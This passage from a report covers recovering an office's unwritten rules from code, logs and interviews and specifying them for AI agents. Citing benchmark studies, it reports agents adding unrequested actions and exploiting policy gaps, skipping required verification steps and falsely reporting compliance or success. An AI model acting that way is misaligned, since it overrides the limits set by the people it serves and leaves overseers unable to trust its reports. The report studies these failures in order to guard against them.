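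The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state later reviewed 22,427 that the computer had decided alone and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). In a wider review of more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty, the agency reversed about 44,000 and began refunding US$20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

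The most important rule missing from MiDAS was in the written law rather than in the examiners' tacit judgement. A finding of fraud required the agency to determine that the claimant had intentionally misled it, and MiDAS had no programming that could establish this. As with Robodebt, comparing the software with the law would have exposed the mistake without any interviews with examiners.

Other faults also came from bad design. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records obtained by the *Detroit Free Press* pointed to a failure in importing data, so the system often accused people on incomplete information. The agency also averaged wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over longer periods.

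The tacit practices the agency lost are harder to establish. Before MiDAS, an experienced examiner might have phoned a claimant, heard that a question on the form had confused her, and recognised an honest mistake. The state's reviews checked whether fraud findings were correct, not how often examiners had done this.

Cases with some staff involvement offer a partial comparison with the fully automated ones. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaged wages were a factor in 72% of the reversals. The error rate was about half that of the fully automated cases, perhaps because staff caught some mistakes. But the two groups may have contained different kinds of case, and the court found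 that staff could decide cases using the same logic trees. An examiner who has to follow the tree can make little use of her experience, so staff involvement is weak evidence that the office kept her judgement.

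## Confirming recovered rules with people and records

A rule recovered from code is only a candidate until someone with authority over it accepts it. The benefits office has three candidates: the fee after 30 days, the exemption for District 07 and the hold for X9. Before the director can judge them, the team has to find out why each rule exists, where staff depart from it and how those cases turned out. The code's history is usually the easiest place to start.

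### Tickets, version history and messages

Version-control software shows who last changed each line of a program and when. For the District 07 line, the team could use the date to find that month's change tickets, one of which might mention a memo or a meeting. Many old programs predate such software, so their only history may be a few dated comments.

Messages between colleagues can contain reasons that nobody put in a ticket. *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that answers employees' questions about company data and can search chat messages and documents. When someone asked why use of one feature had dipped in December, the agent explained that a logging fault had begun on 13 November and the company had been undercounting, which the usage figures alone would not have shown.

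Meta (2026) used more than 50 agents to document a data pipeline of over 4,100 files. For each module, an agent answered five questions, including what undocumented knowledge the code comments contained. The agents found more than 50 patterns that were not obvious from the code, and wrote 59 short guides for other agents. One pattern was that dozens of values must not be deleted even though they are marked "deprecated", because compatibility with stored or transmitted data depends on them. In early tests on six tasks, agents with the guides made about 40% fewer tool calls.

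Meta says this knowledge existed only in engineers' heads, but the agents recovered it by reading files, so the files must have contained traces of it. Meta does not mention interviewing the engineers, and the critics that scored the guides were also agents. In the benefits office, the same approach would find District 07 quickly but would probably miss what X9 means to the clerks.

Yahoo has written up its institutional knowledge as 87 skills, which are packages of instructions that agents can load. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) reports an anonymous survey in which 67 engineers estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. This is evidence that engineers find the skills useful, but not that each skill states what Yahoo intends.

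Even a clear ticket, such as one from 2009 that reads "Per director's decision," explains only why a programmer added a line. The current director may never have heard of the decision.

### Override and correction logs

An override log records when staff rejected what the software proposed, so it is a good place to look for exceptions. Hospitals have studied these logs closely because their record systems interrupt doctors and nurses with alerts. *Cranky comments* examined the reasons staff typed when they overrode alerts. The comments exposed malfunctions in 26% of all active alert rules in one system. The researchers regard this figure as a lower bound and suggest that a hospital with few resources could just search the comments for irritable words.

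However, many staff type nothing useful. According to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, staff at two Saudi hospitals selected no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode. They typed a comment for fewer than one in 200 overridden alerts, and 68% of those comments were nonsense, such as a single letter.

The Mayo Clinic combined its logs with interviews. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, found that 11 of about 1,500 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides in six months. Staff overrode those 11 about 95% of the time. A panel of more than 30 experts reviewed the eight with steady numbers and attributed four to regulatory requirements. A hospital must keep a required alert even if nurses dismiss it, so a high override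 rate doesn't show that a rule is unintended.

Another alert, about isolating infectious patients, began firing much more often in April 2023, and the panel didn't recognise it. A technical group found no error in its logic, so an analyst who had only the code would have found nothing wrong. Interviews with the site's staff pointed to the clinic's decision to end universal masking at about that time. The alert had also begun as a tool for infection-control administrators, and someone had later modified it to interrupt nurses and doctors.

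Clerks have nothing to override in the late-fee program, because they enter X9 before it runs. But the office may have a log of fees that clerks later cancelled by hand. If 45 of 60 cancelled fees had been charged to families who had sent in a death certificate, the team would discover the office's leniency towards bereaved families without knowing about X9.

Agents can collect corrections as they work. OpenAI's data agent offers to save what it learns from a user's correction, either for that user or for everyone. This is convenient for database queries, but in the benefits office, a clerk who saved "use X9 after a death" for everyone would have made a rule that the director had never seen. A saved correction should therefore start as another candidate rule.

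### Case files and rare exceptions

Case files show what staff did with particular families, and may reveal more than the staff can explain. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with maths tutoring. The researchers gave GPT-4o conversations in which a pupil had made a mistake, each with one reply from a novice and one from an expert teacher. The model then listed the steps the experts seemed to follow. Other researchers had already produced a three-step guide by interviewing expert teachers.

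Roughly 90 people per group, none with experience of tutoring maths, then used one of the guides to answer pupils' mistakes. Those with the model's guide came closer to the experts' scores than those with the guide from the interviews. The model had mainly picked up how experts communicate with pupils. This supports reading files as well as interviewing people. However, the experiment treated the experts' replies as the standard, while a benefits file may show a clerk doing something the office doesn't approve of.

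A team can use the same formula as for parallel running to estimate how many files to sample. To have a 95% chance of seeing an exception that occurs in a proportion p of cases, it must read about 3/p randomly chosen files. For an exception that occurs once in 5,000 cases, that is about 15,000 files. At three minutes a file, one person would need 750 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work.

Finding all of several rare exceptions takes more files than finding one. If the office had 20 exceptions, each arising independently once in 5,000 cases, 15,000 files would have only a 36% chance of including all 20. For a 95% chance, the team would need about 30,000 files.

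Choosing files by the traces that exceptions leave is much more efficient. Suppose clerks alter 2% of cases by hand, and the rare exception always involves such a change. The exception arises once in every 100 altered cases, so checking 300 of those files is enough. However, the team will miss any exception that leaves no such trace.

The formula also works only if the reader recognises the exception. With 400 X9 cases among 40,000 late repayments, a random sample of 300 files would very probably contain at least one. But a reader who trusted the manual would take X9 to mean "address unknown" and miss the exception.

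### Asking where candidate programs disagree

Interviews can uncover the judgement behind a decision, but people leave out much of their familiar work when they describe it from memory. Interviewers usually learn more by asking about particular cases. TiCoder, the tool that Lahiri discusses, chooses such cases systematically.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, explain the method. A developer describes a function in words, and a language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. Each test consists of an input and an expected output. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and scores each test t:

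s(t) = min(a, b) / max(a, b)

Here a is the number of candidates that pass the test and b is the number that fail it. A test that splits the candidates evenly scores 1, while a test that they all pass scores 0. TiCoder prompts the developer about the highest-scoring test, because either answer will eliminate a large share of the candidates. It deletes the candidates that contradict the answer, then prompts the developer about another test.

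Suppose a model reads the code and the manual and writes five versions of the X9 rule. Three hold every case marked X9, as the program does. The other two follow the manual's definition more closely and also check that the address is missing.

| Test | Versions that pass | Versions that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X9, no address on file: hold | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| X9, address on file: hold | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
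| No X9, address on file: no hold | 5 | 0 | 0 |

TiCoder would ask about the second test, which is the right question. A clerk would answer yes and, if asked why, would explain about the bereaved families. The director, who knows only the manual, might well answer no, and TiCoder would then delete all three versions that protect those families. The method also needs varied candidates. If all five had copied the program, every test in the table would have scored 0, and nothing would have prompted the tool to ask about addresses.

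Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 people, mostly PhD students and some Microsoft staff, though Lahiri calls them professional developers. Each person did three short Python tasks, each with a different form of assistance. In each task, they had to pick the one correct program from an initial set of five. Participants evaluated the code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder, and 84% of the time when they first accepted or rejected two proposed tests. When they had to supply the expected outputs themselves, the figure was 64%, which was not a statistically significant improvement on 40%.

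One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to work out the answer themselves said 3. The researchers warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. Because a wrong answer deletes every correct program, they consider it essential to let people skip a question.

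In the study's larger test, accuracy rose by an average of about 46 percentage points within five questions, but the answers came from a reference solution instead of a person and were always right. The benefits office has no comparable source of answers.

### Pairing a case that works with one that fails

TiCoder can ask only about differences between its candidates. O-I-B-A-R (OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION, RESULT), which Li and Zhao proposed in August 2026, starts from failures that people remember, so it can bring in facts that no candidate contains.

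OPEN is a judgement that could be wrong and the setting where it applies. IS is a condition under which the judgement holds. BUT is a real case in which following the judgement went badly. The analyst compares IS with BUT to find the single variable that explains the different outcomes. If several variables changed, the analyst splits the incident into several IS and BUT pairs.

An interview with one of the benefits clerks might go as follows:

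- **OPEN:** The office should send a reminder to any family that is late with a repayment and has a known address.
- **IS:** A family forgot the due date, received the letter and paid.
- **BUT:** A letter reached a man a week after his wife's funeral. He rang the office in tears.
- **Missing variable:** Both families were late and both addresses were known, but one had had a recent death.
- **Question to settle before acting:** Has someone in this family died recently?

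"The family has no known address" would not work as the BUT because it only reverses a condition already in the rule, so the analyst would learn nothing new from it. Li and Zhao call the last item a *suspension*, a question that the office knows it must answer but has not yet answered for the current case.

ACTION is what the office does next, and RESULT is what happens. A result can confirm the rule, show that a boundary should move, or reveal another variable. If a hold is still in place two years after a death, the hold needs a time limit. If a reminder reaches parents whose child is in intensive care, changing the length of the bereavement hold won't help, and the rule needs a variable for serious illness.

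Li and Zhao present the scheme as a proposal to be tested. Their only demonstration is a small program, which confirms the logical point that a rule specifying only where it applies cannot be used to distinguish a known exception from a case with missing information. They suggest comparing the scheme with ordinary written rules and with established interview methods, such as the critical decision method, in which interviewers already ask experts about unusual incidents. They accept that their scheme would be less convincing if independent analysts could not agree on the variables.

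The two methods would work well in sequence. From the clerk's story, the team learns that bereavement matters and can then write candidate rules that include it. These rules might differ in whether they hold a case for three months or six, and in whether they waive the fee or only postpone it. TiCoder's scoring would identify the cases on which the rules differ, and the team could ask the director about those cases.

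An agent might conduct some of the interviews. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built one that questions employees about a table of data. It starts with junior staff, follows up their suggestions about whom to ask, and criticises its description of the table after each answer. It recovered the complete description in 94.9% of 864 simulations, sometimes without speaking to the only specialist. But language models played all the employees, whereas a real clerk also has to decide whether to tell an agent about a practice that breaks a rule in the manual.

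### Staff who keep quiet and experts who disagree

If clerks conceal their workarounds, a recovery project can appear finished when it isn't. Li and Zhao call this "silence-induced false stability", in which new exceptions stop appearing because people have stopped reporting them. The 3/p calculation then fails, because 15,000 cases without a reported exception are weak evidence if staff had reasons not to report any.

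Li and Zhao base this concern on earlier research into why employees stay silent and did not measure concealment themselves. The hospital barcode study offers more direct evidence, because the log alone would not have revealed that nurses used spare barcodes. Observation on the wards is a useful check on both logs and interviews.

Li and Zhao want organisations to settle, among other questions, whether a record needs a person's name at all and whether to keep learning records apart from disciplinary ones. To recover the X9 rule, the team needs to know what clerks use the code for and roughly how often, but not which clerk used it. The director could promise before the interviews that nobody will be punished for describing an unofficial practice. The promise would need limits, because a clerk who enters X9 to spare her brother a fee is also working around the system.

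Experts who speak freely may still disagree, sometimes because one of them has misunderstood the case. Half of the TiCoder participants who had to work out the missing number got it wrong, although the question had a definite answer. The team should therefore first check that everyone has understood the case. Agreement can also depend on what people are judging. When Cho and colleagues had experienced tutors rate the same replies, the tutors' agreement was 0.82 on usefulness, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.58 to 0.64 on whether a reply sounded human.

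Two clerks may also disagree because they have different cases in mind. If one would hold a case after a death and the other would not, the first may be thinking of a parent and the second of a distant cousin. Pairing their cases, as in O-I-B-A-R, could reveal that the relationship matters. If they still disagree about the same family, more interviews won't settle it. The team should report both views to the director, because a majority vote among clerks would hide a choice that the director should make.

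### Getting a sign-off that means something

Sending the director a list of 500 rules with a box to tick beside each is probably a poor way to confirm them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether written specifications would guarantee that a team won a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose among three answers and were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve, so they did well on valid specifications but were more often wrong than right on those that allowed the team to lose. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

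Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as English text and some as decision trees, and the format made no significant difference. The specifications described movement over time, which is harder to picture than a late fee, but the result suggests that turning a mined rule into plain English is not enough to make approval reliable.

Expert reviewers can miss gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification, labelled "strong" by experts, for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element in the result to appear in both lists but did not require the result to include every shared element. A program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. An automated check found the gap by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification rejected the altered versions. The benefits office could make the same mistake with the rule "hold a case only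 if the family is bereaved", which a program that never held any case would satisfy.

Reviewers also get tired of repeated requests for confirmation. According to *Why do users override alerts?*, clinicians do not accept about 90% of alerts, sometimes for valid reasons, and badly timed or irrelevant alerts can lead to fatigue. Approving rules is a different task, but a director who has approved 200 obvious rules is unlikely to read the next one closely. The team should send the director the rules that conflict with a source, lack an explanation or affect what people owe. Managers with authority over routine matters can confirm the rest.

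The team can also measure how carefully people review. It could add 20 altered rules to a batch, much as the French researchers reversed a comparison sign to test law students. If a reviewer approved 12 of them, their other approvals would deserve little weight. The team would have to tell reviewers in advance that some rules were false, and remove those rules afterwards.

For X9, the director needs one page explaining that the manual defines the code as "address unknown", that clerks also enter it after a death, and that up to 310 of last year's 400 cases may be death cases. The page should include questions about specific families, such as whether a widow with a known address should pay the fee at 45 days and whether she should still have a hold after a year. It should also identify who has the power to waive the fee, because if a regulation requires the fee, the director may be able to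 stop the letters but not the charge.

The director might approve a separate code for bereavement, with a six-month hold and no fee. The record should include the decision, its date, the legal authority for it, the evidence the director saw and a review date. At the Mayo Clinic, staff who propose a new alert have had to report on its value within three months, and the committee in charge has since added continuous monitoring. Later checks matter because policy can change while an alert's logic is still sound, as happened with the isolation alert when the clinic's masking policy changed.

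## How explicit is explicit enough for an agent

Suppose the benefits office's director has approved a separate code for bereavement, with a six-month hold and no fee. The office writes this down with its other confirmed rules and gives them all to an agent that will handle late repayments from start to finish. The rules still don't mention a foster child's death or a flood that closes the post office. The clerks never had complete instructions either, so completeness is probably the wrong standard.

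A specification is explicit enough, or *sufficient*, if the agent acts acceptably both in the cases the specification covers and in those it leaves out. As before, I(x) is the set of outcomes the responsible authority would accept in case x. Let A(x) be what the agent does in that case when it works from the specification. If I(x) is defined, A(x) should belong to it. If nobody has formed an intention about the case, the agent should escalate it, meaning pass it to someone with the authority to decide, and do nothing irreversible in the meantime. Agents can treat the same case differently from one run to the next, so the office has to decide how often it will tolerate a wrong outcome.

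Whether a specification is explicit enough depends on the agent as well as the text. A new model may fill a gap in the specification differently from the old one, so the office has to test again whenever it changes models, even if no rule has changed.

### Limits that nobody had to write down

When a repayment was overdue, the old program could only hold the case, leave it alone or add $15. It could not promise to cancel a debt, call a family's employer or move a due date, so nobody wrote rules against these actions. An agent with email and access to the case records could take all of them. Rule mining won't recover these prohibitions because they aren't in the code.

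The agent also has to interpret words. The program applied "more than 30 days" the same way every night, but an agent that reads about a death in a letter must decide whether the death counts under the new rule. An agent may also invent a response to a case nobody foresaw, where the program would have applied its usual conditions.

Agents sometimes take actions that nobody requested. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, which describes tests of customer-service agents, reports that many models take the expected actions and then add others. In one example, the agent both files a fraud dispute and orders a replacement card.

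An institution can build some of the old limits into the agent's tools. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline under a written policy. The shop's policy had two gaps, but neither caused a failure, because the ordering software rejected any action that would have exploited them. According to the airline's policy, the booking software does not check whether a customer is eligible for a cancellation or compensation. Gaps in that policy affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks. The airline's rules are also more complicated, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tools.

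Even so, the approach takes little work. If the office's fee tool accepts only $15, and only once per repayment, the agent can't break either rule however it reads the manual. The office then needs to spell out only what its tools can't enforce, such as when a family deserves more time.

### Contracts, boxes and a vase

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that no one can state an AI system's objective completely, for much the same reasons that no one can write a complete contract. Even a contract as specific as 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. Drafters can't foresee every event, and covering even the foreseeable ones takes time and money. Some terms would depend on facts that no court could verify. Sometimes the parties leave a term open on purpose, because they will know more later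 or expect a judge to settle it. The same reasons apply in the benefits office, where nobody foresaw the flood and no database field records whether a family is grieving.

Incomplete contracts still work, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with an example from earlier AI safety research. A robot earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. It knocks over a vase in its path because its reward doesn't account for vases. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase. Their contract has an implied term against breaking things, which they can infer from law, custom and the likely reaction of other people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI with human goals will also need such outside norms to fill the gaps.

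One objection is that this problem has largely gone away. The robot in the example had only its reward to guide it, while current language models have learned from human writing that people don't like broken vases. A model would also know, without being given a rule, that a widow shouldn't get a threatening letter a week after the funeral.

But norms differ between places, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield emphasise. Breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain urgent medical supplies, and unthinkable if the vase is sacred. An institution's own rules are even more specific to their setting. Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, gave models purchase requests from employees of an invented company. Without the company's rules, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each reached the right outcome only 30% of the time. They often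 approved purchases that the company prohibited. These are older models, but a newer one would also have to be given an invented company's rules.

Employees who face a gap can also ask a colleague or supervisor. Cao points out that agents usually can't, so they fill the gap themselves. An office can give an agent someone to ask, but then it has to tell the agent when to ask.

### How well agents follow written policy

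Writing more rules won't make an agent reliable if it often breaks clear ones. The best-known tests of whether agents follow rules come from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. In τ-bench and τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer, and the agent works from a policy document and a set of tools. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), each τ²-bench task in the domains it used requires the agent either to refuse a request or to make the correct change. The agent passes only if the database ends in the right state and the conversation meets the task's requirements. An agent that did whatever customers asked would fail the tasks that require a refusal.

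Leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the tasks in these older tests, according to Sierra. They do much worse when the policy is long and scattered. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses an imaginary bank with 698 documents covering its products, procedures and tools. A task requires about 19 of them on average. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules and the card's history require the agent to cancel it instead.

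In March 2026, the best model passed 25.5% of the 97 tasks on a single try. Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty, because the best score was still about 40% when models were given them. Scores have since risen. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the same test, with 51.3%.

*HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark closer to office work, places agents in 65 simulated companies, each with an expert-written handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Surge AI, which publishes the benchmark, gives the example of an expense over $5,000 that needs a manager's approval in a particular chat channel. The grading covers prohibited actions as well as required ones. In July 2026, the best agent passed 36.2% of its attempts. Typical failures included following a recent request that conflicted with the handbook, skipping checks, and falsely reporting compliance.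 Claude Opus 5.5 leads the later rankings on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page with 52.3%.

These scores show that an agent can be given the right rule and still break it, so a sufficient specification for today's agents may need to be shorter and plainer than one for experienced staff. The scores don't predict how an agent would do in the benefits office, whose rules are far simpler than the bank's.

### The same task four times

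A family would expect the same decision no matter which day its letter arrived. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses τ-bench partly because its long conversations make it possible to measure how consistent an agent is and how its errors accumulate.

According to Sierra, GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of tasks in the banking test on one try, but only 20.6% on all four tries. If every task had been equally hard and the tries independent, it would have passed only 0.374<sup>4</sup>, or about 2%, on all four. The actual figure was much higher because the agent could do some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. Still, a single success was weak evidence of reliability, since after passing a task once, the agent had only about a 55% chance (20.6/37.4) of passing it three more times.

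An office should therefore run each test case several times before relying on the agent. It can then automate the kinds of cases the agent handles correctly every time and leave the rest to people.

### When the rules conflict or run out

Most of these tests assume that the policy determines one right answer. Cao checked this assumption by auditing the airline and shop policies clause by clause, and found 17 places where a competent employee could justify more than one action. They fall into five types:

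| Type of gap | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|
| The policy doesn't cover the situation | A flood closes the post office |
| A rule covers the topic but omits an edge case | The hold after a death lasts six months, but a second death occurs in month five |
| Two clear rules conflict | The manual requires a reminder, while the bereavement rule forbids letters |
| A rule relies on an undefined term | "Family" might or might not include a foster child |
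| Nobody has said whether two permitted steps may follow each other | A clerk cancels an overpayment record and enters it again, which resets the due date |

The last type caused trouble at the airline. Its policy prohibits flight changes on basic economy tickets but lets any passenger upgrade to a better cabin, and passengers with better tickets can change flights. The policy does not specify whether a passenger may upgrade in order to change flights. Some agents upgraded the customer and then changed the flights, while others refused.

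Cao gave GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four attempts at each task. On the seven airline tasks with such gaps, the models succeeded 37% of the time on average, compared with 51% on the other tasks, and their results varied more between attempts. GPT-5 did best of the three on the other tasks, at 64.5%, but succeeded only 32.1% of the time on the seven. It was the most likely to look for workarounds, while Kimi was the most cautious and Mistral the least consistent.

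Agent error explains only part of the lower scores. A run counts as a failure whenever it departs from the one answer the test's designers chose, even if the policy permits the agent's choice. The designers had an outcome in mind but hadn't written it down, and three capable models chose differently, which is a warning to any institution about its own specification.

A later version of the test revised all seven tasks but left the policy unchanged. As a result, two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite answers, with the upgrade trick allowed in one and refused in the other. Adding one sentence to the policy would have settled both tasks. An office that corrects its agent one complaint at a time could easily create the same kind of contradiction.

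Some conflicts have no correct answer until someone ranks the sources. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents whose standing procedure conflicts with what they remember of a user's preferences. Neither source takes precedence, so the paper measures which one an agent favours. An agent that had both the manual's definition of X9 and a clerk's note about bereaved families would face the same problem, and the office might never learn why it followed one over the other.

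### What spelling out the rules achieves

The best evidence that explicitness helps comes from *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on standard operating procedures, the step-by-step instructions that companies give their staff. *SOP-Bench* points to a real clinic's procedure for registering patients. Two of its steps require staff to verify a patient's insurance without explaining how, or why it happens twice, though experienced staff presumably know. The researchers had a language model write procedures with similar flaws for ten industries, and people checked them. Two common agent designs completed 27% and 48% of the tasks.

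Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, rewrote the procedures from a later version of the test. For each step, they named the exact tool to use, gave the thresholds for decisions and explained how to handle edge cases. They also marked requirements with words such as MUST and SHOULD. With the rewritten procedures, the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 83% across 12 subject areas, up from 61%. In early trials, adding the capitalised words alone or attaching a list of tools to the original text made almost no difference, so the gain apparently came from supplying the missing details. It may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same tasks to correct faults in the new procedures and later to score the model.

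Unexpectedly, the clearer procedures sometimes led agents to work out the answer from the text and skip the required checks. In one area, where the agent verifies a business before accepting it as a client, 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that bypassed the procedure. An agent in the benefits office might grant relief to every family that mentions a death, without looking for a certificate. It would usually be right, but the office would have no evidence to produce in an audit.

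Schabert and Peters reduced this problem with software that gives the agent one step at a time and waits for it to report a result. The share of runs that reached the correct answer without following the required process fell from 2.1–4.5%, depending on the model, to 0.3% or less. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points for the three more capable models, with the largest losses in procedures with many branches, where it helps to look ahead.

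Strict delivery also makes a bad procedure fail more consistently. If the office had put the manual's definition of X9 into such a system, the agent would have left the code off every bereaved family's case, with a complete record showing that it had followed each step.

### A shared memory with owners

An institution with hundreds of agents has to keep their rules consistent. If each agent has its own instructions, someone who changes a threshold must find every copy. In July 2026, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, who work at the software company SAP Signavio, proposed an *organisational memory*, a shared store of rules that all the agents consult. It divides policies and procedures into "process atoms", each containing a single rule. The bereavement rule might look like this:

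| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Hold repayments after a death |
| Source | Director's decision, with its date |
| Where it applies | Late repayments from a family with a death in the past six months |
| Action | Enter the bereavement code, stop letters and charge no fee |
| Purpose | Avoid pursuing grieving families |
| Tags | Benefits, repayments, late fees |

Every rule also has an owner, such as the finance department, and the memory controls who may read or change it. Software compares each proposed rule with the existing ones and flags duplicates and conflicts. A person then approves, edits or rejects the change. When an agent starts a task, it receives only the rules that apply.

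The office would also need to keep old versions of each rule with the dates they applied. A family appealing a decision from March could then see the rule that was in force then, and the office could find every case that a faulty version affected.

In the purchasing test, the agents that scored 30% without company rules scored 88% and 95% with this memory. A more ordinary setup, which searched the company's documents for passages similar to the request, scored 70% and 80%. It failed when an employee asked for notebooks without naming a cost centre, the department that would pay. A finance policy required one for every purchase, but the search missed that policy because it didn't resemble a request for notebooks.

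The test had only ten scenarios and 11 rules, all in written documents. It supports the claim that organised rules work better than a document search, but it didn't test whether the memory could capture a practice like the clerks' use of X9. Most of the remaining errors were refusals of legitimate purchases, because the software had extracted one rule with too broad a scope. A human owner might have caught that by reading the "where it applies" line carefully.

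### When asking is worth the cost

However good the memory is, the agent will meet cases in which it should ask. Let p be the chance that following the rule would be wrong in this case, H the harm if it is, and c the cost of asking a person. The expected harm of deciding alone is p × H, so the agent should decide alone if

p × H < c, or equivalently p < c / H.

If a clerk's answer costs $8 and a wrong decision causes $400 of harm, the threshold is 8/400, or 2%. Suppose a tool mined a rule that has a 7% chance of being wrong, and confirmation by staff and the director would reduce that chance to 1%.

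| Rule | Expected harm of deciding alone | Cost of asking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As mined, 7% | $28 | $8 | Ask |
| After confirmation, 1% | $4 | $8 | Decide alone |

Over 1,000 cases, asking every time would cost $8,000. Using the unconfirmed rule without asking would cause $28,000 of expected harm, and using the confirmed rule would cause $4,000. Confirming the rule is therefore worth up to $4,000 compared with asking every time, which would pay for many hours of interviews. A decision that relies on several rules needs more care because their errors compound.

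The formula holds only if the clerk always answers correctly. If the clerk is wrong in a proportion q of cases, asking costs c + qH, and the agent should decide alone when p < q + c/H. If q is 1%, the threshold rises to 3%.

It also treats each question as separate, although a doubtful rule usually affects many families. If the mined rule is wrong, it will be wrong in the next case too, so the agent should ask about the rule once rather than for every family. Suppose a rule covers 1,000 cases, settling it takes $200 of the director's time, and an error does $400 of harm in each case. Settling the rule is worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeds 200/400,000, or 0.05%. By that standard, nearly every rule that affects what people owe deserves a human decision before the agent uses it.

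Harm is the hardest number to estimate. A wrongly charged late fee costs a family $15, which would put the threshold at 53%, so the agent would almost never ask. That might be tolerable for a fee the office can refund, but the $15 leaves out the distress of receiving a letter after a funeral. A false finding of fraud, like those Michigan's MiDAS system made, could easily do $10,000 of harm, which would put the threshold at 0.08%. The office pays for the clerk's time while the family bears most of the harm, so an office that counted only its own costs would set the threshold too high. If the rule may be unlawful, the calculation doesn't apply, because no saving would entitle the office to use that rule.

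### Can an agent tell when it is likely to be wrong?

The formula works only if the estimate of p is reasonably accurate. An agent is *well calibrated* if its stated chances match what happens, so that about 2% of the decisions it gives a 2% chance of error turn out to be wrong. An overconfident agent that puts the risk at 1% when it is really 7% will decide alone, accepting $28 of expected harm to avoid asking a question that costs $8.

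*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) found that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. It also found that models trained to predict whether they knew an answer made less well-calibrated predictions on new kinds of task. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the training after GPT-4's initial learning from text worsened its calibration on a multiple-choice exam. Both papers tested old models on questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence of how well a current agent can judge an office's unwritten rules.

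The agent tests mostly score what the agent did rather than how sure it was, but the failures they describe suggest overconfidence. Shi and colleagues found that when a customer's request was unclear, some models committed to an early guess instead of asking. In Factory's coding tests, agents that failed usually still reported success.

Running the agent several times and escalating when the results differ might help. Cao found that results varied more on tasks with policy gaps, which gives this some support. But runs can also agree on a wrong answer. One airline task depended on whether a customer had to change or cancel a booking before receiving compensation. The models consistently treated the policy as requiring this, while the test's designers had intended a more generous rule. All 12 runs failed, so comparing them would not have led to escalation.

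The office doesn't have to rely entirely on the agent's own estimate. It can check a random sample of mined rules and, if 21 of 300 are wrong, use 7% as the starting estimate of the chance that any other mined rule is wrong. The agent then has to judge only whether the case fits the rule.

An instruction can also name the facts that the agent must establish before acting. Li and Zhao propose that an agent hand over a case when it can't reliably determine a value the decision depends on. "Escalate complex cases" leaves the agent to define complexity. With "Escalate if you can't tell whether someone in the family has died in the past six months", the agent knows what to check and the clerk knows what to find out. The agent must still recognise when it can't tell, but this is easier to test than a percentage. The office can write sample letters that leave the fact unclear and count how often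 the agent escalates.

Finally, someone has to review cases that the agent decided alone, including those it was most confident about. If a reviewer checks a random sample of 150 cases that the agent decided alone and finds no errors, the office can be about 95% confident that the error rate for such cases is below 2%. The reviewer should be someone like the clerks, who would recognise a bereaved family's case even if every field on the form agreed with the manual.
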